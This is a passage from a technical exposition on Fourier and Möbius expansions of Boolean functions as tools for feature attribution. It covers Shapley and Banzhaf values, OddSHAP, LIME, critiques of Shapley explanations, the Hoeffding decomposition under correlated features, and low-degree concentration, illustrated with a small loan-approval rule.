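No coefficient on an even-sized set affects a Shapley value. Suppose a lender approves when exactly one of two features holds, so that g = x₁x₂. This is a parity, so both features have influence 1. The only nonzero coefficient is on a set of size two, so both Shapley values are 0. In each order, the first feature added changes a refusal to an approval and the second reverses that, so each feature contributes +1 in half the orders and -1 in the other half. The Banzhaf values are also 0.

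The zeros are specific to this comparison. For an applicant with feature 1 alone, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1 because it is the only reason for the approval. If masking replaces a feature with a coin toss instead of a "no", the all-yes applicant's Shapley values are -1/4 each, which together account for the drop from an average approval score of 1/2 to this applicant's 0. In every case, Shapley values do not depend on the even-sized part of the masking function, and the masking method determines which of the rule's coefficients end up in that part.

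Swapping every "yes" and "no" in a mask reverses the odd-sized parities and leaves the even-sized ones unchanged, so half the difference between the outputs on a mask and on its complement contains only odd-sized terms. This helps explain a popular sampling trick. Many estimators run the model on random masks, fit a simple function to the outputs and return that function's Shapley values. Practitioners had found that adding each mask's complement to the sample makes the estimates more accurate. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that with such pairs, and with equal weights on the two members of each pair, the least-squares problem splits into separate fits for the odd and even parts, so errors in the even part can't affect the estimate. For odd k, a paired fit that uses interactions of up to k features gives the same Shapley values as one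 that goes up to k + 1, so a linear fit already accounts for all pairwise interactions.

Their estimator, OddSHAP, doesn't fit the even part at all. It runs the model on paired masks and trains boosted decision trees, a sum of many small trees, on the results. It extracts the largest coefficients for odd-sized feature sets from the trees, then refits them together with all the single-feature terms. OddSHAP uses the trees only to select terms, so errors in their predictions don't carry over into the final scores. As the sample grows to cover every mask, the estimates converge to the true Shapley values.

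Fumagalli and colleagues tested eleven estimators on eight models with 14 to 101 features, using about 100 model runs per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5, compared with 2.6 for the runner-up. It roughly tied with the runner-up on the smallest problems and did better on those with 30 or more features. With 10,000 runs, adding about a thousand terms cut the error at least sixfold compared with a linear fit, but adding too many caused overfitting. OddSHAP's running time grows with the cube of the sample size unless the user caps the number of terms.

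Another estimator, by Zhou and colleagues, also relies on the cancellation of even-sized sets, but it assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. In the same tests, its error was less than a sixth of OddSHAP's for a tree-based model on a cancer dataset, but about 35 times OddSHAP's for a neural network that classifies film reviews. Fumagalli and colleagues trace the difference to these larger interactions, which were negligible in most of the tree models and substantial in the neural networks.

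### Attributions as linear fits

LIME, another widely used explanation method, fits a linear function to the model's outputs on masked inputs. It gives more weight to masks that remove less of the input and uses a penalty that pushes small slopes to zero. If all masks have equal weight and there is no penalty, the best linear fit consists of the constant and single-feature Fourier terms. The slopes of this fit are the Banzhaf values, even though LIME isn't based on voting theory.

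Weighting the masks changes the slopes. If the weight falls by a constant factor for each masked feature, the fit is equivalent to keeping each feature independently with some probability p above 1/2. Each feature's slope is then its average marginal contribution at t = p. With p = 3/4, the loan rule's slopes are 15/16 for feature 1 and 3/16 for each of the others, because the applicant nearly always has a guarantor or a house, and income then decides the outcome. LIME's usual weights follow a different curve but have a similar effect.

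Shapley values are also the slopes of a weighted linear fit to the model. The fit gives more weight to nearly full and nearly empty masks, and it must match the model exactly on the full and empty masks. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values this way.

A fit that matches those two masks can be poor on the others. For the loan rule, the sum of the kept features' Shapley values explains 64% of the variance of the approval score over all eight masks, while the best linear fit explains 73%. The gap can be much larger in practice. On film reviews of 32 to 63 words, Kang and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.67 for LIME, 0.68 for Banzhaf values and -0.25 for Shapley values. A negative figure means that always guessing the average output would predict better. Shapley values divide up one difference in output, so low faithfulness doesn't make them wrong, but it rules out using their partial sums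 to predict the model's output when words are missing.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. They call an explanation efficient at an input if it reproduces the model's output there, and a method consistent if it gives the same explanation for every input. Their proof is that a single explanation that reproduces the output on every input is the same function as the model, so it is too complicated to count as an explanation whenever the model is.

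The loan rule shows the conflict. If the all-yes applicant loses the house, the remaining Shapley values add up to 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, but the model's approval score is still 1. Recomputing the values for the applicant without the house restores efficiency because they again add up to 1, but it reduces the house's value to 0 and triples the guarantor's from 1/6 to 1/2.

The theorem also has a quantitative version. If the inputs are divided into regions, each with its own simple explanation, the errors of these explanations plus their distances from the average explanation add up to at least the error of the average explanation, by the triangle inequality. So if every local explanation is exact, the explanations must differ from one another by at least that error, measured by their total distance from the average.

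Zhang and colleagues suggest a weaker goal than efficiency. An explanation is truthful for a chosen family of parities if its coefficients on that family equal the model's. If the family contains only the constant and the single features, the truthful explanation of the loan rule is the points system obtained earlier by dropping the pairs and the triple.

### Möbius coefficients and interaction indices

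Parities are not the only way to write a function on bits. Let a_i be 1 if feature i is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The loan rule's approval score is then

v = a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ - a₁a₂a₃.

Each product is an "and", which equals 1 only when all its features hold. The coefficients in this expansion are the Möbius coefficients, also called Harsanyi dividends. Each one measures what a group of features adds to the output beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups. The coefficient is 1 for income with a guarantor and 1 for income with a house. It is -1 for all three together, because the two pairs would otherwise add up to 2, while an approved loan has an output of 1.

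Since x_i = 1 - 2a_i, each parity expands into "and" terms on its subsets. Let v̂(S) be the Fourier coefficients of the approval score, which equal -ĝ(S)/2 for nonempty S. Collecting terms gives

m(T) = (-2)^|T| Σ v̂(S), summed over the sets S that contain T.

The Shapley value splits each dividend m(T) equally among the members of T, so feature 1 gets 1/2 + 1/2 - 1/3 = 2/3. The Banzhaf value gives each member m(T)/2^(|T|-1), so feature 1 gets 1/2 + 1/2 - 1/4 = 3/4. Attribution therefore takes little compute when the formula is short. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) computes both values in linear time for functions written in weighted versions of two standard logical forms, "or of ands" and "and of ors". For general models, exact Shapley values are hard to compute (see "Rare rules and exponential costs").

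A function with few terms in one basis can have many in the other. The approval score of a rule that requires ten features is the single Möbius term a₁a₂...a₁₀, but in the Fourier basis it has 1,024 coefficients, all of size 1/1,024. The best linear fit captures only 10 of the 1,023 nonconstant terms, and so about 1% of the variance. The parity of ten features is the reverse, with one Fourier coefficient and 1,024 Möbius coefficients, the largest of which is also 1,024. A method that searches for a few large terms will therefore find an "and" easily in the Möbius basis and a parity easily in the Fourier basis. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adds a conversion to a third basis, built from "or" terms.

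Errors in the outputs affect Fourier coefficients less than Möbius coefficients. A Fourier coefficient is the average of the outputs after each is multiplied by 1 or -1, so if every output is off by at most 0.01, so is the coefficient. The Möbius coefficient of a ten-feature set adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs without dividing, so its error can reach 10.24. Kang and colleagues therefore search for interactions in the Fourier basis and convert the result afterwards ("Recovering interactions by querying the model" describes the search).

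Interaction indices extend attribution from single features to groups. The Banzhaf interaction index of a pair is the average of v(both) - v(first only) - v(second only) + v(neither) over all settings of the other features. For any set S of features, the index is the Fourier coefficient v̂(S) multiplied by (-2)^|S|, which gives 4v̂(S) for a pair. The index is +1/2 for income and guarantor, because each makes the other more useful, and -1/2 for guarantor and house, because each can replace the other.

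Two other indices, Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, come from fitting a polynomial in the a_i to the model, with each term limited to a chosen number of features. Faith-Banzhaf weights all masks equally, so by Parseval's identity the best fit keeps the model's Fourier terms up to the chosen size. Converting these to "and" terms gives the indices. Faith-Shap uses the Shapley weights and requires the polynomial to match the model on the full and empty masks. The table applies all of these indices to the loan rule, with Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap limited to terms of at most two features.

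| Set | v̂ | Möbius | Banzhaf interaction | Faith-Banzhaf | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 | -1/8 | 0 |
| {1} | -3/8 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| {2} or {3} | -1/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 1/8 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {2, 3} | -1/8 | 0 | -1/2 | -1/2 | -1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1/8 | -1 | -1 | not fitted | not fitted |

Income alone scores 0, 3/4, 1/4 or 1/6, depending on the column, and all four are correct. The Möbius coefficient measures the effect of income when no other feature is present, the Banzhaf index averages that effect over the other features that might be present, and the indices in the last two columns assign part of it to pairs that include income. A reader who sees "the contribution of income" can't tell which of these it means without the name of the index.

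### Dropping the small coefficients

Any method that recovers only part of a spectrum needs a guarantee that the missing terms don't distort the attributions much. Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, gives one for a different kind of masking, in which independent random draws replace the masked features. For uniform yes/no features, a parity then survives, with its actual value, when the mask keeps all its features, and averages to zero otherwise. The terms ĝ(S)x_S become the Möbius coefficients of the masking function. Splitting each one equally among its members gives the Shapley value of feature i for the output g at input x:

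φ_i = Σ ĝ(S) x_S/|S|, summed over all sets S that contain i.

Even-sized sets now count. Morales proves a version of this formula for features with any number of values and any independent distribution.

Suppose an approximation keeps some terms and drops the rest. The error in φ_i is a sum of the dropped coefficients, each multiplied by ±1/|S|, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds it:

error ≤ √(Σ 1/|S|²) · √(dropped spectral weight),

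where the first sum runs over the dropped sets that contain i. If the points system replaces the loan rule, the dropped weight is 1/4. For feature 1 the first sum is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/9, so the bound is about 0.39. The actual error for the all-yes applicant is 1/6.

The first factor limits how useful this bound is. With thirty features and an approximation that keeps only sets of up to three, the factor is nearly 1,600, so the dropped weight must be below about four parts in a billion to guarantee an error under 0.1. The error reaches the bound only if the dropped weight is spread over hundreds of millions of sets whose terms all have the same sign at this input. If the investigator knows that the dropped weight lies on a few sets, the sum can be limited to those sets, and the bound becomes useful.

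Morales also tried truncation on a network trained to predict strokes from the records of 4,795 patients. The approximation used terms with at most three features, and its importance rankings broadly agreed with KernelSHAP's. Once the approximation was built, computing the attributions for each age group took a few milliseconds instead of eight to ten minutes. But agreement didn't make the scores medically meaningful. In the youngest groups, which contained no strokes, both methods ranked "ever married" first. Morales attributes this to the strong correlation between marriage and age (see "When features are not independent").

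### Can an irrelevant feature have a high score?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that even exact Shapley values mislead. Their argument has four steps:

1. A decision's explanations are its minimal sufficient reasons, meaning the certificates (sets of feature values that fix the decision) from which no member can be left out.
2. A feature is relevant to the decision if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise.
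3. A measure of importance should give zero to irrelevant features and a nonzero score to relevant ones.
4. Shapley values, with masked features averaged over all their values, violate this in both directions.

A feature that is irrelevant to a decision can have a nonzero Shapley value, and a relevant one can have a value of zero. For example, suppose a rule checks feature 2 for applicants who have feature 1 and feature 3 for everyone else, and approves those who have the checked feature. It refuses an applicant with features 1 and 3 but not 2. The only minimal sufficient reason for the refusal is that the applicant has feature 1 and lacks feature 2, so feature 3 is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value for the approval score is 1/8. For an applicant with all three features, feature 1 is relevant because features 1 and 2 together guarantee approval, but its Shapley value is 0.

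Both numbers follow from the rule's spectrum, g = 1/2 x₂ + 1/2 x₃ - 1/2 x₁x₂ + 1/2 x₁x₃. For the refused applicant, the two terms with feature 3 contribute -1/2 and +1/4 to its Shapley value for g, which gives -1/4, or +1/8 on the approval scale. For the applicant with all three features, the two terms with feature 1 cancel, so its Shapley value is 0. An all-no baseline doesn't help, because it gives the refused applicant scores of -1/2, 0 and +1/2 for features 1, 2 and 3, which ranks the irrelevant feature 3 above the relevant feature 2.

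Later papers show that such cases also occur in larger functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for every even number of features starting at four, there is a Boolean function and an input for which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score and a relevant one gets zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an especially simple case with numerical outputs. The model returns 1 whenever feature 1 holds. Otherwise it returns 3/2 if feature 2 holds and -1/2 if it doesn't. For an input with both features, feature 1 alone determines the output but scores 0, while feature 2 scores 1/4.

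One reply rejects the third step because a Shapley value measures something different, namely how the average output moves as the feature values become known. In the first example, learning that feature 3 is "yes" raises the chance of approval from 1/2 to 3/4 for someone who knows nothing else about the applicant, so a positive score is correct. The objection still applies to the way people use the scores. An applicant who reads a score as a reason for the decision would conclude that feature 3 played a part in a refusal, even though changing that feature couldn't have changed the outcome.

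The critics' solution is to keep the Shapley value but change the function it divides up. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the use of average outputs. Létoffé and colleagues instead give a set of features the value 1 if it is a sufficient reason and 0 if it isn't. The refused applicant's scores become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. For the applicant with all three features, a sufficient reason must contain feature 2 and at least one of the others, as in the loan rule, so the scores are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. With this function, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

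But the corrected scores are hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva pointed out in 2023 that scores with this property would reveal which features are relevant. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, even for a class of circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues therefore check sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, and a set that passes this check may fail on an input outside the sample. They compared the resulting rankings with those of SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, on eleven datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical top features, the average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 on handwritten digits. The choice of function therefore matters in practice, but these results don't establish which ranking serves a user better.

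### Can the same scores describe different behaviour?

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim raise a more general objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). They consider attributions that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Shapley values have both properties. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, that a model can be altered near an input without changing its scores. They prove that a user who has only the scores may do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near that input, for example whether changing a feature would change the output.

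For example, one lender might approve applicants who have exactly one of two features (an exclusive-or), while another refuses everyone. For an applicant with both features, compared with a baseline that has neither, both features have Shapley value 0 under both rules. Yet giving up one feature would get this applicant a loan from the first lender but not from the second. More generally, a linear attribution turns 2^n coefficients into n scores, so very different functions must share the same scores.

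Bilodeau and colleagues themselves suggest deciding what the user needs to know, then running the model to find out. For the two lenders, one query with feature 1 switched to "no" gives the answer. This works well for questions about a single change, but less well for questions about combinations of changes, because the number of combinations grows quickly.

One can also question whether the class of models is so rich. If the masking function has degree 1, its single-feature scores and baseline output determine it completely, and an investigator can use them to calculate the effect of any change. This is no longer true once the function can include pair terms, because functions with different pair coefficients can have the same Shapley values. How much an attribution reveals about behaviour therefore depends on how much of the model's spectral weight is on sets of two or more features.

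## When features are not independent

The averages in the previous sections give all 2^n inputs equal weight. *MCMC Learning* (2013), which extends Fourier methods to some correlated distributions, says this assumption "would rarely, if ever, be applicable in practice". Most loan applicants have an income, for example, and people with an income are more likely to own a house. One-hot codes are furthest from equal weights because most strings are impossible. With ten types of housing, only 10 of the 1,024 possible strings can describe an applicant.

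### Two features that always agree

Suppose a form has one box for a steady income (x₁) and another for the employer's confirmation of it (x₂), and a clerk sends back every form on which the two differ. Then x₁ = x₂ in every case the model receives. The models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 give the same output on all of these cases, but the influences of the two boxes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/4, 1/4) respectively.

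Each pair of influences is correct for its own function. But influence is defined over all four combinations of the two boxes, and the lender's decisions cover only two of them. Past decisions therefore cannot show which model the lender uses, no matter how many there are. An investigator who can query the model can find out by submitting one form with "yes" in box 1 and "no" in box 2, because the three candidate models output -1, +1 and 0 on it.

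The decisions don't even limit how large the influences can be. For any number c, the model x₁ + c(x₁ - x₂) also agrees with the other three on every real case, and its influences are (1 + c)² and c². With c = 9 they are 100 and 81. So the decision alone cannot support the statement "box 1 decided this application, and box 2 did not", which is about the function, including its outputs on forms that never arrive.

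### Independent features with unequal odds

Skewed features cause little trouble if they are independent. Let p_i be the probability that feature i is "yes". With "yes" coded as -1, the feature has mean μ_i = 1 - 2p_i and standard deviation σ_i = 2√(p_i(1 - p_i)). The biased transform standardises each feature before multiplying, as in *Quantum Advantage in Non-Interactive Source Simulation* (2024):

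φ_S(x) = the product of (x_i - μ_i)/σ_i over the features i in S.

The coefficient on S is the average of g · φ_S over the population. Each factor of φ_S averages to 0 and its square averages to 1, so if the features are independent, the functions φ_S are orthogonal: the product of any two different ones averages to 0. The expansion is still unique if no p_i is 0 or 1, and the squared coefficients still sum to the average of g².

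However, these functions do not multiply the way parities do, so *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations* (2025) avoids calling the expansion a Fourier transform. The square of x_i is 1, but the square of φ_i is 1 - (2μ_i/σ_i)φ_i, so a feature shared by two sets no longer drops out when their functions are multiplied.

Unequal odds can reverse a ranking of features. Suppose that 90% of applicants have an income, 10% have a guarantor and 10% have a house. In the loan rule, income decides the outcome only for applicants with a guarantor or a house, 19% of the population. A guarantor decides it for those with an income and no house, 81% of the population. With equal odds, the figures were 75% for income and 25% for a guarantor. In the corrected spectral formula for influence, the weight on the sets that contain feature i equals its flip probability times σ_i², where σ_i² is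 0.36 for each feature here.

Unequal odds also give single-feature terms to rules that had none. Suppose 75% of applicants have each feature, independently of the other. The lender who approves applicants with exactly one of two features then approves 25% of those with feature 1 and 75% of those without it, because most applicants have feature 2. The coefficient on feature 1 is about -0.43, compared with 0 under equal odds. *Decision trees are PAC-learnable from most product distributions* (2008) uses this effect to find the relevant features of a parity.

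For a feature with c possible values, Morales replaces the single factor with c - 1 orthogonal functions of that feature. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) builds these functions by assigning each category a number, and any choice of distinct numbers gives a valid basis. This avoids one-hot codes, which allow bit strings that don't correspond to any category.

### The Hoeffding decomposition

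Both transforms are cases of the Hoeffding decomposition, or functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. It writes g as a sum of components g_S, one for each set S of features, where g_S depends only on the features in S. When features are independent, g_S is the average of g given the values of the features in S, minus the components of all smaller subsets of S. For yes/no features, this gives g_S = ĝ(S)φ_S.

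With correlated features, the same recipe produces interactions that the model doesn't have. Suppose that boxes 1 and 2 are each "yes" half the time and now agree on 90% of forms, a correlation of 0.8. For the model (x₁ + x₂)/2, the average output given x₁ is 0.9x₁, because x₁ also helps to predict x₂, and the average given x₂ is 0.9x₂ for the same reason. These add up to 0.9(x₁ + x₂), which overshoots the model, so the recipe adds an "interaction" of -0.4(x₁ + x₂), even though the model only averages its two inputs. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that the recipe gives the right components only when the features are independent.

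Stone and later Hooker developed the generalised decomposition, which requires hierarchical orthogonality. This means that the product of each component g_S with any function of a strict subset of the features in S must average to zero, so g_S contains only what those functions can't express. For the model above, the components are x₁/2 and x₂/2, with no interaction.

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur proved in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) that this decomposition exists and is unique for a class of dependent features. Il Idrissi and colleagues extended the result to features that meet two conditions. First, no group of features may completely determine another, which excludes the duplicate boxes. Second, a matrix of correlations between groups of features must be positive definite, which excludes nearly complete dependence. Yes/no features have a unique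 decomposition if every combination has positive probability.

| Property | Independent, any odds | Dependent, every combination possible | Some combinations impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components add up to g | yes | yes | yes, on inputs that occur |
| Unique | yes | yes | no |
| Orthogonal | all sets | nested sets only | not guaranteed |
| Squares add up | yes | no, covariances enter | no |

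When features are dependent, the squared coefficients no longer add up to the variance, and this matters most for reading a spectrum. For example, a lender might approve only if both boxes are "yes". If the boxes are independent and each is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", the decision has variance 3/4, with 1/4 from each single feature and 1/4 from the pair. If the boxes instead have correlation 0.8, the variance is 0.99. The single-feature components still have variance 0.25 each, and the pair has 0.09. The remaining 0.40 comes from covariance between the two single-feature components, so it belongs to neither alone. Il Idrissi and colleagues report it separately, as a "correlative contribution" of 0.20 for each feature. These contributions can be negative, so they can't serve as shares of the variance.

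One way to restore orthogonality is to process the features in a fixed order and keep only the part of each that the earlier ones don't predict. The squares then add up to the total variance again, but each feature's share depends on the order. For (x₁ + x₂)/2 with correlation 0.8, the feature that comes first receives 0.81 of the total variance of 0.90, and the other receives 0.09.

### An explicit basis for dependent features

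Hooker's version defines the components as the solution of an optimisation problem, which is hard to solve in general. For yes/no features, Ferrere and colleagues found an explicit basis in 2025:

ψ_S(x) = x_S / (2^|S| · p_S(x)),

where p_S(x) is the probability that a random input from the population matches x on the features in S. If all inputs are equally likely, the denominator is 1 and ψ_S is the ordinary parity. If the features are independent, ψ_S is a rescaled φ_S.

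Dividing by p_S makes ψ_S orthogonal to ψ_T whenever T is a strict subset of S. To average their product, we multiply it by the probability of each combination of values in S and add up the results. That probability cancels the p_S in the denominator. For each setting of the features in T, the remaining terms are equal in size, half positive and half negative, so they sum to zero.

Coefficients are harder to compute when features are not independent. The average of g · ψ_S now mixes the coefficient on S with those of other sets, and separating them exactly requires solving 2^n linear equations. An investigator can no longer use about 4,240 samples to estimate one coefficient on its own. Ferrere and colleagues instead keep only single features, or single features and pairs, and fit their coefficients by least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. They applied this to tree-based models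 and neural networks on six datasets. Fidelity here is R², the share of the variance in the model's output that the fit reproduces on the dataset.

| Dataset | Bits | Largest sets kept | Fidelity, trees | Fidelity, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea (protein variants) | 13 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 35 | 1 | 0.90 | not tested |
| SGEMM (computing times) | 40 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
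| GB1 (protein variants) | 80 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mushrooms | 116 | 1 | 1.00 | not tested |
| avGFP (protein variants) | 233 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Each fit took between 0.02 seconds and about two minutes, and then gave attributions for every row of the dataset. On GB1, a third of the variance remains unexplained even when all pairs are included. The figure for trees on avGFP is high partly because the model was weak, explaining only 59% of the variance in the measurements.

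Comparisons with other methods provide less evidence. Bar charts of the ten most important features look much the same for the new method and for TreeSHAP, SHAP's version for tree models, on all six datasets. For neural networks, the charts compare the method with KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP on one random input per dataset, plus twelve on Entacmaea. Ferrere and colleagues give no numerical measure of agreement. They also compare their method with TreeHFD, an algorithm that estimates the Hoeffding decomposition of tree models, but only on Entacmaea. That dataset contains each of the 2^13 = 8,192 combinations once, so its features are independent, each feature's two values are equally common, and the ordinary parities would have been enough. The comparison with TreeHFD therefore doesn't test the method on dependent features.

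*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the basis to continuous features by replacing parities with polynomials. Components of at most two features reproduced between 85% and 100% of the variance of 21 models, some of which were additive by design. In a test where the true components were known, several explanation methods came close to them, but the correlation between features was only 1/6.

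### When some combinations never occur

One-hot codes and duplicates violate the condition for uniqueness. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases. Suppose one bit means a person rents their home, another means they own it, and nobody does both. Only three combinations occur, so a constant and two single-feature terms can express any function of them. An interaction between renting and owning adds nothing, but the ordinary transform would still include one, based partly on the model's output for a person who does both. Even the orthogonality of nested sets fails here, because the function ψ for this pair averages to -1/4 over the population instead of zero.

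Ferrere and colleagues call the selection of terms for two identical features an arbitrary "attribution choice". Their earlier method, for yes/no features, uses a penalty that includes the sum of squared coefficients, which is smallest when the two boxes share the weight equally. Their method for categorical features goes through the sets in a fixed order and skips any term that earlier terms already express, so it gives all the weight to box 1. In a test of the categorical method, the model was the sign of X₁ - X₂ + X₃/2, and X₃ always equalled X₂. The decomposition gave X₃ no role, even though the model's formula uses it.

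Real tables often contain only a tiny fraction of the possible feature combinations. The mushroom data have 22 categorical features and about 10^14 possible combinations, of which 8,124 occur. On those rows, single-feature terms reproduce the model almost perfectly. They fit models trained on other data much less well, with an R² of 0.45 for the board game Connect-4, 0.36 for the computer game Dota 2 and 0.003 for poker hands, where one card is almost no help in predicting the value of the hand. A good fit on sparse data also does not constrain the model's outputs on the missing combinations.

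### Masking as a choice of distribution

An investigator can make the bits of a mask independent by setting each one with a fair coin toss. But the model needs a complete input, so the investigator must still choose how to fill in the removed features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists the three most popular methods. Baseline removal inserts a fixed value. Marginal removal draws values from the population regardless of the remaining features. Conditional removal draws them from cases that match the remaining features.

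The table illustrates the difference with the Shapley values of the duplicate boxes, 1 and 2, for an applicant with "yes" in both. The values are on the approval scale and assume that half of all applicants have "yes" in both boxes and the rest have "no" in both.

| Model | Baseline "no" | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x₂ | 0, 1 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
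| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Baseline and marginal removal run the model on mismatched forms, so they distinguish the three models. Conditional removal never runs the model on mismatched forms, because either box determines the other, so it cannot distinguish them. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) proves more generally that models with similar outputs on the population have similar conditional explanations. Marginal explanations lack this guarantee. For example, when x₁ and x₂ always match, the model x₁ + c(x₁ - x₂) has the same outputs for every c, but changing c can make its marginal explanations arbitrarily different.

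The same choice arises with text. Deleting "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting four of the six words can leave a fragment unlike any review. A language model that fills the gap from context produces realistic sentences, but it may well put "never" back, since "never fails to impress" is a common phrase. The word would then get little credit because its neighbours predict it. ("Recovering interactions by querying the model" describes masking experiments on language models.)

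### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. An explanation that is true to the model describes the function, including its outputs on unrealistic inputs. One that is true to the data describes how the outputs relate to features in the population.

The best argument for marginal removal is that circumstances change. If the lender dismisses the clerk who checks the boxes, mismatched forms will start to arrive, and the three models will treat them differently. Only querying the models on forms that can't occur today can reveal this in advance. Marginal removal also assigns zero to any feature the model doesn't use, and it requires no knowledge of how the features are related. Like a flip, it changes only the values in the computer, as *Algorithms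 to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) stresses.

The best argument for the second is that training barely constrains a model's outputs where there are no data. The influences of 100 and 81 are accurate for the model with c = 9, but they describe behaviour that no applicant has ever encountered. Two equally accurate networks may differ by accident on impossible inputs, and anyone who used those inputs to explain a decision would mistake the accidental difference for a reason behind it.

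Conditional explanations can also expose indirect influence. A lender might remove a sensitive feature from its model and still treat people differently through features correlated with it. Chen and colleagues show the effect with a linear model that predicts deaths within five years from four features, such as age and blood pressure. Body mass index isn't one of them, so its marginal Shapley values are zero, but its conditional values are not. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar and colleagues review a dispute over whether this is a merit. Some researchers want an audit to detect such influence, while others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that isn't an input to the model. A practical drawback is that adding body mass index to the features being explained lowered the other features' scores, although the model hadn't changed.

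Chen and colleagues ran an experiment for each side. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, in that order, to the population average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. The experiment confirms that marginal values identify which entry on the form to change, but it can't show that this is what an explanation should identify.

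The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues chose 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response from them, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because conditional values gave credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. But when they instead fitted a linear model whose penalty spreads weight across correlated genes, marginal values could also spread credit across those genes. A researcher who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of switching to conditional values.

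Conditional removal also requires the distribution of any group of features given any other group, and the data rarely contain enough matching cases to estimate all of these distributions directly. Chen and colleagues assumed that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. Any such assumption is a second model, and its errors affect the attributions along with the behaviour of the model being explained.

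## Low-degree concentration: when small groups of features carry the decision

The complexity an explanation needs depends on the sizes of the feature sets that carry the spectral weight. If nearly all the weight lies on sets of one, two or three features, a formula in single features, pairs and triples reproduces the function closely. A function is ε-concentrated up to degree k if the sets of more than k features carry at most ε of its weight. By Parseval's identity, dropping the terms for those sets gives a mean squared error of at most ε. The theorems below again assume independent features, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

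Low-degree concentration is different from sparsity, where a few coefficients contain the Fourier weight, and from being a junta, a function that depends on only a few features. Three rules on a form with 101 questions show the difference.

| Rule | Features it depends on | Nonzero coefficients | Weight above degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan rule | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Majority | 101 | 2^100 | about 0.25 |
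| Parity of all features | 101 | 1 | 1 |

A k-junta has at most 2^k nonzero coefficients, all on subsets of its k features, so for small k it is sparse and has low degree. Majority is concentrated at low degree but is neither sparse nor a junta. With many features, 64% of its weight is on single features, 74% is on sets of up to three, and 90% is on sets of up to 25. These shares hardly change as more features are added, but the weight is spread evenly over a huge number of sets, and no small group of features predicts the result. The parity of all the features is as sparse as possible because it has only one nonzero coefficient, but that coefficient is at the highest possible degree.

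The "nearly all" in the definition matters because a yes/no rule with no weight above degree d must be a junta, as Nisan and Szegedy showed. The half-difference for a feature i is a polynomial of degree at most d - 1. Unless it is zero everywhere, such a polynomial is nonzero on at least a 2^(1-d) fraction of inputs, so every feature that matters has influence at least 2^(1-d). The influences add up to at most d, so at most d · 2^(d-1) features can matter, which is 12 for degree 3. A yes/no rule that depends on a hundred features therefore can't have degree 3, though it can still be concentrated at degree 3.

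### Total influence limits the high-degree weight

Since total influence counts each set's weight once per feature, weight above degree k contributes more than k times its own size. If the total influence is I, then

weight above degree k ≤ I/k,

and choosing k = I/ε leaves at most ε. An investigator can estimate I from paired queries, so this gives a bound on billions of coefficients without estimating any of them.

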